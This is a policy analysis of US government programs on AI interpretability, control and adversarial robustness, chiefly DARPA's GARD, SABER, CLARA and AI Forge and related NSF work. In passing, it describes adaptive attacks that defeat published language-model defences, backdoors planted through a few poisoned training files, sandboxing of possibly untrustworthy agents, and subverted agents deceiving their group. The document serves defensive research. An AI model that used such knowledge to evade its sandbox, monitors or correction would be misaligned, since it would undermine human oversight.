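Defences have a poor record once the attacker knows about them. Developers usually test a new defence against published attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence, change approach and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences for language models. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. DARPA likewise calls static defences insufficient, and expects attackers to use AI systems that can launch thousands of probes per second.

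These results support the White House's case that there is a problem, but they also give less reason to expect a research program to solve it soon. Researchers may make attacks slower and more expensive without ruling them out. That would still be useful to an army, since armies rarely expect their defences to stop every attack.

### The armed forces did not wait

The Defense Department's wide use of frontier models seems at odds with the argument that their unpredictability makes them so hard to use in defence. In 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. It also reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents.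 Anthropic, which was not among the eight companies, says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

All of this went ahead without a breakthrough in interpretability. The objection refutes a strong version of the argument, that nobody can use a model responsibly until somebody can explain it, but it does not refute the White House's more cautious wording.

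The usage figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Tens of millions of prompts from 1.3 million people is well under one per person per day. The Department said the platform had cut many tasks from months to days, but it didn't publish an error rate or say in how many of those tasks a mistake could kill someone. A sergeant who asks a model to shorten a memo can read the result before she sends it, and if the model has invented a date, she loses only a few minutes correcting it.

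Supporters of the argument can therefore reply that office work and lethal work need different kinds of assurance. The Department already grades its requirements this way outside weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under it, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified input and review it about as rigorously as code written by hand. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. The Department wants the speed that AI brings and accepts the human checking that comes with it. This suggests that the White House's third step would be better put as a claim that unpredictability makes a model more work to use, and that the work grows with the harm an unnoticed error could do.

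The relevant standard for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the original version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It listed software errors, communication problems and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't prohibit such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to establish that a weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt.

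That last requirement is far more demanding than 3,000 clean trials. The directive sets no numerical failure rate, but adaptive attackers have beaten published defences so easily that a developer who tested a language model only on a fixed set of questions would have trouble arguing that she had met the standard. The White House's argument is most persuasive here, because the Department's rule requires prediction under attack and nobody has a good way to make such a prediction for a frontier model.

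The standard may change, however, because the White House ordered in NSPM-11 an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The White House wants the Department to adopt AI faster and to assure that every system it adopts is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

### Between the office and the weapon

Many military tasks lie between writing memos and operating autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the Department and other security agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A commander may fire a missile because of an analyst's summary. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, so a model that only advises a planner can fall outside it even when lives depend on the advice.

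The usual safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But the article also describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, that envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. Its drafters thought the speed of future warfare might require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledged that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

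The value of a human check depends on what the reviewer can see and how long she has. An officer who reviews 200 suggested targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. That may be enough if the suggestion comes with a clear photograph of a launcher. But if it rests on a model's summary of hundreds of intercepted messages, she can't check the reasoning in that time and will probably approve or reject the suggestion based on how much she trusts the model. An interpretability tool that flagged the summaries most likely to be wrong would help her considerably, even if it didn't explain the whole model.

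Military interest in autonomy is growing. Vincent (2026) reports, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command, its planners received an internal memo with near-term deadlines. A new command makes questions about assurance harder to postpone, but it doesn't show that the armed forces will put language models in charge of weapons, since many autonomous systems use much simpler software.

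### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, argued in public about the kind of use the White House had in mind. The Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions in its contracts, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Reliability was only part of the dispute. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was largely technical. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence, but said that today's frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons needed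 proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist.

The Department's public reply was about authority. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S. military". An official could agree with Amodei that a model is too unreliable for a weapon and still think that the Department, rather than a company, should decide. The White House later took the Department's side on authority. In NSPM-11, it told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or prevent its use.

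Unlike the usage figures, the dispute gives the plan's argument a specific military use that a leading developer refused to support, partly because its product was too unreliable. The refusal is some evidence for the argument, since companies seldom volunteer that their products are unfit for a customer's purpose. But Amodei's statement gave no failure rates or test results, and he was defending a contract position at the time. His claim agrees with the White House's third step, but it comes from one interested party, and other companies signed agreements that cover lawful operational use.

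### Why the government should pay

The last assumption is that the government should fund the research. DARPA, like the Institute for Progress before it, argues that companies neglect work with no immediate commercial payoff, such as certification for life-and-death use. This is plausible for some of the work. A bank has no reason to study how paint on a roof affects a model that looks for missile launchers, and a company can't easily study a classified mission even if it wants to.

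The argument is less convincing for the general methods. Anthropic carried out the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its staff worked on the poisoning experiments with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Banks and hospitals also want models that don't fail unexpectedly, so a company may make money from better methods. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making its systems more reliable for autonomous weapons, but that the Department had not accepted. If that is accurate, a lack of commercial interest was not the obstacle in this case.

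Public money is easiest to justify for work that a company would do badly or keep to itself, such as attacking models under military conditions or independently checking whether interpretability tools predict failures. Some of the money might be better spent on realistic tests than on explaining how models work. In NSPM-11, the White House made research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability a priority for national security agencies, and separately called for standard test methods and an AI test range. It didn't say how agencies should choose between understanding models better and testing them in more realistic battlefield conditions if they couldn't afford both.

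## Earlier and parallel programs at DARPA and NSF

DARPA was already preparing to fund new robustness research when the White House published the plan, and both DARPA and NSF had funded work on explaining AI systems. Judging what the plan added requires knowing when each program became public, what kind of AI it covers, and whether the agency presents it as a response to the plan. Award dates can mislead because an agency may take a year to get from announcing a program to signing contracts, and some awards made after July 2025 come from programs that DARPA designed before then.

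### Explainable AI

DARPA ran its Explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks had become good at labelling pictures and playing games, but their users could not tell why a network gave a particular answer. DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems that could explain their outputs, and another group to study what psychologists know about explanation. Some teams worked on helping analysts pick out events in images and video, and others on helping operators decide how far to rely on an autonomous system, usually in a simulation.

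A typical product was a heat map highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. For the vehicle model that mistakes a lorry in the desert for a missile launcher, the map would highlight the sand. Other teams produced explanations in words or showed the user similar cases from the training data.

DARPA also wanted evidence that the explanations helped people, so the teams ran user studies with more than 12,000 participants in all. The teams measured whether users liked an explanation, whether it gave them an accurate idea of how the system worked, and whether they did the task better with it.

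Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations didn't always improve their performance. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for users to need them, and complicated ones could take so much effort to read that performance suffered. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for military use, where catching mistakes is especially important. But a buyer who judges explanations by user satisfaction may choose ones that don't improve performance.

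DARPA gathered software and research from its Explainable AI program into a public toolkit and ended the program the year before ChatGPT came out. A heat map of what influenced a model's output is easy to read on a photograph, but it is much less useful when the model has written a two-page summary of a hundred documents, because the influence may be spread over thousands of words. In its 2025 diagnosis, the White House repeated much of the reasoning behind Explainable AI but applied it to models that the program's researchers had hardly begun to study.

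### GARD

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019, and its teams began work about a year later. At the time, researchers typically built a defence against one known attack, and others soon got past it with a different one. DARPA asked the GARD teams for a theory of what makes a model vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a shared way to test those defences.

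GARD's most lasting results are its testing tools. Armory is a testbed on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences and compare the results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that anyone can download. IBM started it before GARD and developed it further with DARPA funding. Another team printed patterns designed to fool object detectors and photographed them in public places, producing more than 1,000 images with real shadows, distances and camera angles. Some of the patterns still fooled the detectors, though less reliably than attacks on digital images. In 2024 DARPA transferred GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

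GARD did not produce the guaranteed robustness named in its title. Mathematical guarantees usually cover small, precisely defined changes to an input, but an enemy can make other changes, such as painting an object. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that defences for language models were still failing against adaptive attackers in 2025. GARD mainly contributed a better way to find out that a defence doesn't work.

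### SABER: attacking vehicles in the field

On its web page for SABER, a later program, DARPA says researchers have known since 2014 how to manipulate a model if they control its input. But they have usually tested their attacks with far more control than an enemy would have on a battlefield, so the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown.

Because of that uncertainty, the Defense Department might field a vehicle that an enemy can easily disable, or reject a useful one because of an attack that only works indoors. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to resolve the uncertainty by attacking real systems in realistic conditions. DARPA wants to build an AI red team, a group of experts who play the enemy, and to give the Department a repeatable procedure for such tests. The Department has long had an established process for testing the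 cybersecurity of its systems in the field. Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who managed the program, told prospective applicants in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the Department had no equivalent for AI.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), lays out a 24-month program with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises, and two months to write up the results. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four week-long experiments. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' new tools in the other three.

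The rules are meant to keep the exercises close to wartime conditions. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. It also has to attack through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly doesn't count. The Department already knows how to test for ordinary hacking, and SABER looks for weaknesses that a vehicle has only because it relies on a model.

DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

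effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1, and DARPA can change them for each exercise. The score rises as the attack becomes more damaging, or quicker or cheaper to produce. DARPA wants the score to be 10 per cent above the baseline in the second experiment of each exercise, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the last.

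Suppose DARPA gives performance a weight of 0.5, and time and cost 0.25 each. In the first experiment, the red team slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.8, and both T and C are 0.6. The score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A 40 per cent improvement would raise it to 2. The team could achieve this either by slowing the vehicle to 8 kilometres an hour with T and C unchanged, or by slowing it only to 16 again but cutting both T and C to 0.2.

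Both results matter to a commander, since an enemy can repeat an attack many times if it takes few resources. But she would respond to them differently, and she can't tell from the score alone which one she faces. The targets are relative to the baseline, so a red team that starts badly will find it easier to improve. Bastian's slides treat the inverse of the score as a stand-in for security risk, which is confusing, because the inverse gets smaller as the attacks get better.

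SABER covers only part of what the White House asked for. DARPA limited the exercises mainly to "discriminative" AI, which interprets data, for example by labelling objects in camera images, rather than generative AI, which produces text or images. The vehicle-labelling model would qualify, but the language model that picks a road for a convoy would not, even though the White House's passage is mostly about language models.

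DARPA announced SABER before the plan was published, so the plan cannot have caused it. SAM Daily's *Future Program* (2025) carries a DARPA notice about SABER dated 30 January 2025, a week after Trump ordered his advisers to write the plan. DARPA published the call on 12 March. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025) reported that DARPA had moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June. Companies had submitted their proposals seven weeks before the plan came out.

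The awards followed in February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) is a notice, dated 1 February, of a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems. HigherGov's federal contract database entry *HR001126CE029* lists Lockheed Martin's award at up to $4,699,075. The two total about $8.6 million, which is a minimum for the program's planned cost because DARPA expected to hire several contractors and must also pay for the government's red team and the exercises. Both contracts reimburse the company's costs and add a fixed fee, so the sums are ceilings and not money already spent.

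HigherGov lists the BAE contract as running for two years. If the program's 24 months began with the February awards, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, the drones will follow from March to November 2027, and the program will finish in January 2028. On that schedule, two of the eight experiments would have taken place by October 2026. DARPA expected some of the work to be secret, so outsiders may never see the results in detail. It also required each lead contractor to be an American organisation with at least three US citizens in key management posts who held secret-level clearances, which suits defence companies much better than university laboratories.

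### CLARA: putting logic inside the model

DARPA's 2026 program Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) aims to develop new systems that produce a proof along with each answer, so that nobody has to work out afterwards where the answer came from. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, usually start with a neural network that has already been trained.

DARPA's CLARA program combines two old branches of AI, machine learning and automated reasoning. Machine learning, which includes language models, finds patterns in examples. It copes with messy data but gives weak assurance that an answer is right. Automated reasoning draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. People can check every step, but someone has to supply the rules, and the calculation can take too long to be practical. DARPA defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability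 to humans", based on logical proofs (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*).

Companies already connect machine-learning models to separate reasoning tools. For example, a chatbot might send a sum to a calculator. On its *CLARA* web page, DARPA calls this "tack-on" approach a limited way of adding safeguards. The chatbot can still misread the question before it calls the calculator, or ignore the result. CLARA requires reasoning to be part of both how the model learns and how it reaches each answer.

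*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by program manager Benjamin Grosof (2026), used an existing system called DeepProbLog to show that this is possible. In a standard exercise, DeepProbLog learns to add two handwritten digits from training data that labels each pair only with its sum. A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible digits in each picture, and a logical rule does the addition.

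Suppose the network thinks the first picture is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, and that the second is a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The rule then gives these probabilities for the sum:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
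| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

If the correct sum is 8, the training adjusts the network to make 3 more likely for the first picture and 5 for the second. Nobody has to label the individual digits, because the training uses the addition rule to work back from the sum. The user can also see that the answer is 8 because the network read the pictures as a 3 and a 5, and 3 plus 5 is 8.

The proof covers the addition but not the reading of the pictures. If the network misreads an 8 as a 3, the system will correctly prove that 3 plus 5 is 8 and still give the wrong answer. One of Grosof's military examples is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. Logic can guarantee that the system applies the rule whenever it has recognised a bus, but whether it recognises one under camouflage netting or in fog depends on the network.

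In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a prospective applicant asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a system may accept a school bus in the target area. DARPA replied that it wanted systems to give probabilities along with some indication of their quality, such as upper and lower bounds. For example, a system might report a 0.4 per cent chance that a bus is nearby but add that the true figure could be as high as 3 per cent. An officer with a limit of 1 per cent would then hold fire, though the first number alone would have let her proceed. DARPA's answer did not address how to choose that limit.

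Grosof's evidence that rules can work well comes from a 2015 banking pilot he took part in. The system checked transactions against a Federal Reserve regulation and gave a proof for each conclusion. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual method and raised about 100 times fewer false alarms. However, a banking regulation is an unusually favourable case because lawyers have already written it down as rules, which nobody has done for recognising a launcher in an aerial photograph.

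Making the reasoning fast enough is another problem. Grosof gives the example of 600 true-or-false statements whose probabilities may all depend on one another. A complete description needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰ and far more than any computer can handle. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, numbers.

The saving depends on the groups being independent. If morning fog affects the sensors behind all 60, they may go wrong together, like the 100 drones that shared a model, and the system's proof will be valid only when there is no fog. One applicant pointed out that developers often don't know the right structure beforehand. DARPA answered that learning it from data is one of the technical challenges, and disagreed that this would bring back the impossible calculation.

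The winning teams have 15 months for a feasibility study, and DARPA can then extend the project by nine months. Grosof set measurable requirements for both phases:

| Requirement | Phase 1, 15 months | Phase 2, 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI in one system | At least one learning method and one reasoning method | At least two learning methods and one reasoning method |
| Checkable answers | Full verifiability, with no more errors than the best existing system | The same |
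| Reliability on the whole task | Better than a conventionally built system | The same |
| Computing time | Grows at a manageable rate when the system answers questions | Also grows at a manageable rate during training |
| Training data | No requirement | Less than the best existing system needs |

"Manageable" here means that computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Doubling the size may, for example, multiply the time by four or eight, but must not square it.

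These requirements are more exact than anything in the Action Plan, and they address the common complaint that explainable systems are less accurate than opaque ones. A team fails if its system produces proofs but makes more errors as a result. But each team proposes its own problem and data and helps to identify the system it has to beat, so a sensible team will pick a problem with clear rules. Independent evaluators limit this advantage somewhat by checking the results and setting additional problems at two hackathons, but the hackathons count for only part of one of the six measures.

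In DARPA's CLARA program, some teams develop methods and others build a software library to make the methods work together, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Each award is worth at most $2 million over both phases, including any costs the team pays itself. Up to $60,000 of that is prize money for winning both hackathons. DARPA did not say how many awards it would make.

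CLARA teams can use language models as components, because DARPA counts them as a type of neural network. But DARPA doesn't provide models or access to them, and teams have to pay for computing out of their $2 million. Few teams could train anything close to a frontier model on that budget. CLARA is therefore unlikely to explain why a commercial chatbot gave a particular answer, though it might eventually give the Defense Department an alternative to use where an unexplained answer is unacceptable.

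DARPA published the call on 10 February 2026. It later extended the deadline for proposals to 17 April and set targets of 16 June for awards and 22 June for the start of work (DARPA, 2026). On that schedule, the first phase would end in September 2027 and the second in June 2028. DARPA's web page for the program lists no winners.

It doesn't mention the Action Plan either, and neither do Grosof's slides on the program's motivation and methods or DARPA's answers about its scope and budget. The program's reasoning is still close to the White House's. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that machine learning is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military applications. But DARPA had given a similar reason for Explainable AI almost a decade earlier. Grosof traces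 CLARA's ideas to DARPA's earlier work on logical rules, and cites recent studies that question how well language models reason. This work could have led him to propose the same program without the White House's encouragement.

### NSF's part

NSF's closest match to the plan is the National Deep Inference Fabric. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project in 2024. David Bau, who later told the White House that American researchers lacked access to models' computations, leads it. The fabric runs large models with public weights on shared computers, and researchers send it experiments over the internet. For example, a researcher can change the values at a certain point inside a model while it processes a sentence, and get back the effect on the output. A doctoral student can therefore study a model much too big for her laboratory's machines.

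The project can't show its users the internals of a commercial model whose weights are private, so they may learn a great deal about public models and still have to guess how far their findings apply to the models on the Pentagon's networks. It is also a facility rather than a research program, so students who use it need funding from another source.

NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and planned to spend about $20 million on it. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 and had to show how they would establish that a whole system is safe, including in situations its designers had not foreseen. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards in October 2023 and took its last round of proposals in January 2024, 18 months before the White House called for similar research. The program came close to the AI Action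 Plan's combination of robustness and control. Private donors helped pay for it, which suggests that NSF's own budget had little room for the subject.

NSF also funds larger research centres. In 2023, it and NIST gave $20 million to a University of Maryland-led institute on trustworthy AI in law and society, which studies, among other things, how people affected by AI systems can help design them. Another $20 million institute, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses AI to defend computer networks, which is mostly a different subject from defending AI against attack.

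On 29 July 2025, six days after the plan came out, NSF announced $100 million for a further group of AI institutes. One of them, at Brown University, works on AI assistants that people can trust, with mental health as a test case. NSF had opened the competition in 2023, so the program predates the plan.

### What the plan added

| Program | First public | Main subject | Known money | Relation to the plan |
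|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2016 | Explaining image and decision systems | Not given here | Ended four years before it |
| GARD | 2019 | Defences against deception | Not given here | Ended before it |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | Safety of whole systems | About $20 million planned | Last deadline was before it |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | 2024 | Access to the insides of large models | $9 million | Began before it |
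| SABER | January 2025 | Attacks on military vehicles and drones | About $8.6 million in two contracts | Designed before it, awarded after it |
| CLARA | February 2026 | Systems that prove their answers | Up to $2 million per award | Came after it, with no stated link |

None of these programs clearly exists because of the plan, and DARPA hasn't relabelled SABER to fit it. Both SABER contracts were signed after July 2025, so anyone counting robustness contracts signed since then could wrongly credit the White House with them.

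CLARA is harder to classify. It appeared nearly seven months after the plan, under *Disruptioneering* (2025), a general announcement that DARPA posted on 30 September 2025 for a series of separate calls. The plan could have influenced CLARA in that time, and a program manager who wanted approval for it could have pointed to the White House's support without mentioning it in a public document. But DARPA has cited the plan elsewhere, in its guide for AI Forge, which quotes the recommendation word for word and gives the page number.

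The plan asked for some work that the government was not already doing. DARPA's work on explanation had ended before frontier language models were in wide use, and its current robustness program mostly leaves them out. NSF was funding access to the internals of large models, but not for the military. Control had received the least attention of the three areas. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems covered part of it, while Grosof lists systems that robustly follow a user's intent only as a possible future benefit of CLARA.

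The proposed partnership was also new. Without it, a university group could use NSF's facility to find out why a model fails, and a SABER contractor could exploit a similar failure in a drone, without either knowing about the other's work. A joint program could connect them if DARPA found a way to share results from classified exercises with researchers without clearance.

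## AI Forge's research agenda

DARPA took up the White House's recommendation with AI Forge, a program it developed with NSF and in close collaboration with CAISI. Before universities could compete for funding, DARPA and its partners defined 15 research problems, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

### From one sentence to 15 problems

Work on AI Forge's research agenda started with a workshop in January 2026, six months after the AI Action Plan came out. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), who manages the program at DARPA, also listed NSF and NIST as participants and described the outcome as an unclassified roadmap based on consensus.

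Outsiders can see what the participants agreed on but not what they rejected. DARPA named none of the eight companies in its June announcement and listed no university researchers among the participants, although universities will do the research. The companies were useful at the workshop because they know a great deal about where their models fail, but attending also gave them a say in which of those weaknesses the government would pay others to study.

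On 1 June 2026 DARPA published the agreed list as *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, a guide for university teams. According to *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that DARPA issued the same day, participants defined the challenges at the workshop. DARPA writes in the guide that it also drew on the plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it. DARPA intends to revise the guide every six months because AI research changes quickly.

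The first edition contains these problems, in simplified wording:

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the causes of a model's behaviour and predict it | Build models that know when to ask for help | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures over long runs without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who adapt |
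| Automate explanations | Confine agents to a secure environment | Protect groups of agents |
| Explain an agent's whole series of actions | Correct agents while they are running | Protect models that keep learning |
| Evaluate science done by AI | Predict how an agent will perform in use | Measure robustness credibly |

DARPA's list goes well beyond the White House's argument, which was about why a language model gives a particular answer. Much of the list concerns agents and the long series of actions they take.

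### Interpretability

DARPA's aim here is what it calls operational interpretability. An explanation should help a particular person, such as a commander or an engineer, judge how certain a model is, anticipate its failures and oversee it. DARPA wants teams to measure this with tests that resemble missions. Such tests matter because users in its earlier Explainable AI program often liked explanations that didn't improve their performance.

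Suppose an agent manages supplies for several bases. It reads requests, books lorries and writes notes to itself. At step 12, it reads that the bridge on the northern road will be closed until Thursday, but writes only "northern bridge closed" in its notes. None of the next steps looks wrong, but on Friday, at step 200, the agent relies on that note and sends the northern base's blood plasma to a base in the east.

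An investigator with access to the model's weights could start with a method that shows which words most influenced the decision at step 200. It might pick out "bridge", "plasma" and "Friday", but it wouldn't show which of them caused the mistake, and DARPA wants stronger evidence. She could get that evidence by changing the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California. If she replaces the activity that represents "closed" with the activity for "open" and the plasma goes north, she has probably found the cause.

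Researchers have done similar work in the laboratory. DARPA also wants tools that let an operator predict what a model will do, including under stress and as its behaviour shifts during a mission. For example, the investigator might predict that the agent treats every restriction as permanent unless its notes contain an end date. She could then give it 50 new missions with expired curfews, quarantines and roadworks. If it makes the predicted mistake in nearly all of them, but not when the notes include dates, the unit knows what to fix. DARPA also suggests using such tools to look inside models trained on scientific data for ideas that human scientists haven't had.

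The supplier may refuse to let the investigator see inside the model, so DARPA also wants methods for tracing a failure over a long series of interactions using only the system's inputs and actions. Current methods suit short tests, in which a tester changes one input and watches the next output.

With a complete log, the investigator could restart the agent from step 100, say 20 times. If the plasma goes east in nearly every rerun, something had already gone wrong by step 100, and she tries step 50 next. Halving the range each time gets her to step 12 in about eight rounds, or 160 reruns. But this works only if a single step did most of the damage. If two notes did harm only in combination, there are 19,900 possible pairs to consider, and if the agent drifted a little at every step, there is no single step to find. She also needs realistic stand-ins for the drivers and depots that replied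 to the agent the first time.

A successful team would build tools that monitor a system continuously, detect failures that matter for policy, and keep a verifiable record of what the system did. The Defense Department could then work out whether the fault lay with the supplier, the unit or whoever reported the bridge.

An army might run thousands of agents, far too many for experts to investigate by hand. DARPA wants software that produces explanations automatically, for different kinds of user and from text, images, sound and other sensor data. It is concerned that automation will produce fluent but false explanations and that people will trust them. For example, if the obvious approach is taken and another language model summarises the log, the summary might wrongly blame a fuel shortage on the northern road, which would sound plausible if the log mentions fuel.

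The software would therefore have to keep checking its explanations. It could rerun step 200 with plenty of fuel in the north, and if the plasma still went east, it would reject the explanation. Once it had found the real cause, it could tell the commander which other deliveries were at risk and show the supplier's engineer where the date had disappeared. DARPA also wants explanations to improve as models and missions change, so the checking must continue after the system enters service.

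Knowing what happened at step 200 leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Agents set goals, make plans, call other software and update their memories in a loop, and an error in one of these activities can spread to the rest. Many interpretability methods address why a model produced a certain word, but an operator wants to know why the agent took a series of actions. DARPA is looking for tools that reconstruct an agent's internal state, show how far ahead it was planning, and suggest testable explanations when a monitor detects something unusual. Such tools might show that the supply agent had dropped the northern road from its plans by step 15 and never considered it again.

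DARPA also proposes behavioural "fingerprints", patterns that identify a common type of failure or link it to a particular part of a model's training. For instance, if every agent from one supplier loses dates when it shortens its notes, the supplier may have rewarded brevity too much in training. A unit could then check agents for the fault before they misroute anything.

The agenda also covers how to evaluate science produced by AI. Suppose the army asks an AI research system for a better way to plan deliveries. The system returns a new algorithm, a 90-page proof and a simulation in which delays fall by 30 per cent. Standard benchmarks are too narrow to evaluate this work, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. If the system outperforms every available expert in the subject, even a careful reviewer may miss a mistake.

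A reviewer can run the code, and software can check the proof if the system writes it in a formal language, but whether the simulated roads resemble real roads in wartime is a matter of judgement. DARPA wants methods that combine uncertain judgements by people and AI systems, as well as ways to test automated judges. A team could, for example, plant 20 errors in the proof and count how many the judge finds. A successful method would produce a file of evidence that other scientists could trace, reproduce and build on. This would be valuable, but it mainly concerns whether a result is correct, so it fits awkwardly under interpretability.

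### Control

In the control area, DARPA wants the components of a complete system for keeping AI within the limits that people set, because it thinks current mechanisms don't scale well to more complex models and more varied uses. A model should recognise when a task is beyond its abilities and ask for guidance. An agency should be able to tell which version of a system it is running, what has changed since the last one, and which parts another AI wrote. A sandbox, or closed software environment, should limit what an agent can do and where it can send information, while other software corrects or pauses the agent during a mission without holding up the mission as a whole. Agencies also need tests that predict how the agent will perform in use. DARPA tells researchers who design sandboxes to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, so AI Forge includes control in the narrower sense that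 some AI safety researchers use.

### Adversarial robustness

DARPA assumes that attackers will think, adapt and use their own AI systems, so it wants defences that cover everything from the training data to the mission.

DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee clean data for models that learn from the whole internet. It notes that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues found in poisoning experiments. Because any search will miss some of those files, DARPA wants ways to limit the harm they do. Each team must specify the kind of attacker it assumes and the stage of training at which the attack occurs.

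Developers can limit the harm by dividing the training data into 1,001 parts, training a separate model on each and taking the majority vote of their outputs. An attacker who adds 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models, because each document goes into only one part. If 800 models would have classified a vehicle as a launcher and 201 as a lorry without the attack, "launcher" still wins by at least 550 votes to 451. The method guarantees this, but each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data, which is too little for a frontier language model. A successful project might produce a guarantee that sacrifices less performance, a training method that is harder to poison, or a test that reveals a backdoor even when nobody can find the poisoned files.

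DARPA's second robustness problem is an attacker who keeps interacting with a system and learns from each attempt. A fixed filter stays the same while the attacker learns, so DARPA wants defences that change during the attack. Researchers would model what an attacker knows and wants, and how they might combine small steps into a campaign. The defence would use that model to recognise probing and respond in proportion to the risk.

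Recognising an attack is hard when most users are honest. Suppose a military chat service receives 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them from an attacker. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest prompts will flag 90 attacks and 999 honest prompts. If the service blocks every flagged prompt, its users will look for a way round the service, and the attacker may cause false alarms on purpose. DARPA's goal is to make attacks more expensive while keeping the system usable, which is more realistic than trying to stop every attack.

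When agents work in groups, an attacker who takes over one of them can use it to deceive the others. DARPA wants coordination rules that work even when some members are untrustworthy, incentives that are hard to manipulate, and ways to detect and isolate a subverted agent in real time. If an attacker captures part of the group, the rest should still be able to carry out the main mission.

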